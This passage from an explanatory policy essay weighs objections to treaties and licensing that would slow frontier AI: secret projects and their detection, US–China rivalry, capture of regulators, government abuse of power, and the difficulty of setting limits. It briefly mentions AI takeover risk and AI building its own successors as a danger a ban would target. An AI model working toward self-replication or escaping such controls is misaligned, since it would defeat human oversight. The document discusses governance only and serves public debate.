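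VandeHei also reports that the NSA sometimes slows the release of new models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, officials under a president who called AI takeover a hoax were restraining AI more than their public statements suggested. They were alarmed by a specific finding about codes, which they could accept without believing any forecast about superintelligence.

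### Secret projects

A ban might stop honest developers while others continue in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons after it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Supporters of a treaty reply that a large training run is harder to hide than a biology laboratory. Barnett suggests that inspectors could look for hidden data centers with satellite images, electricity data and records of chip sales. Few researchers can advance frontier AI, so people might also notice if many of them disappeared into a secret program.

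More efficient training would weaken this reply. If training became sixty times more efficient in a year, a run that now takes 100,000 chips would take about 1,700 chips and 2.5 megawatts, which could fit in an ordinary industrial building. Governments may also refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centers. A treaty could therefore probably prevent large secret projects for a few years, but to work for much longer it would need to limit research.

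### Rivalry with China

If the United States alone restrained its companies, China might build the dangerous system first. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If the whole industry matched Anthropic's six-week delay, American companies would lose between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead. They could lose all of it by waiting 60 days for each of six generations.

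A treaty would answer this objection by binding both the United States and China. The two countries dominate AI development, so Barnett thinks an agreement between them could bring in most of their allies. Amodei praises the steps the White House took during Xi Jinping's state visit in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But soon afterward, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports.

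Amodei wants to cooperate with China while continuing to restrict its purchases of advanced chips. The restrictions limit China's stock of chips, which would make a treaty easier to verify, but they also give China reason to suspect that the treaty is meant to keep it behind. American negotiators might have to offer access to chips in monitored data centers to overcome that suspicion.

### Capture by large firms

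Strict rules can protect large companies, which can afford to comply, and regulators may come to share the views of the companies they oversee. In response, Amodei proposes regulating only companies at or near the frontier. This would spare small start-ups, but a company catching up with the leaders would face the costs just as it became a serious competitor. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting Amodei set the pace when Anthropic is winning the race.

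Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but its record is mixed. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found problems but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. AI evaluators would be more useful if they could stop a training run, publish their findings, and keep their jobs when a company disliked those findings. Companies can still lobby against such powers. Legislators should write the law carefully to guard against capture, rather than leave companies to regulate themselves.

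### Abuse of power

A government that can stop any training run could use that power to punish critics, favor the president's friends, or reserve the most capable systems for its own military. If the NSA secretly rejects models, as VandeHei reports, the public can't check whether its reasons are good. Limits on research would threaten ordinary freedoms too. Barnett suggests that governments might have to track researchers and interview them regularly.

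Courts and published criteria could prevent some abuse. Governments could also limit inspections to large data centers and use monitors that reveal little more than whether chips are training a model, though these are still prototypes. Early rules would probably be less oppressive than late ones, because if governments waited until small computers could run a dangerous model, they would have to inspect far more people to find it.

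People who expect superintelligence also reply that having no licensing agency would be worse, because the executives of the first company to build superintelligence could have more power than any such agency. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible has no reason to accept this argument, and may reasonably see the agency as the greater threat.

### Banning what does not exist

Governments have banned things before anyone was known to have done them, although some skeptics argue that a government can't ban something nobody has built. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade nuclear weapons in orbit when no country was known to have put any there, and many countries have outlawed human cloning, which nobody is known to have done. A rule against superintelligence could forbid the steps that lead to it, such as very large training runs or the use of AI to build its own successors,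 so it would not need to define superintelligence perfectly.

The objection is stronger when it concerns where to set the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and wants a ban, said about OpenAI's perplexity chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If people who study AI full-time can't predict this, a legislature will set its limit too low or too high, and it may not find out which for years.

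Limits that are too strict delay benefits such as medical cures, and ones that are too loose could lead to an irreversible disaster. In the essay where he asks for a slowdown, Amodei also mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.
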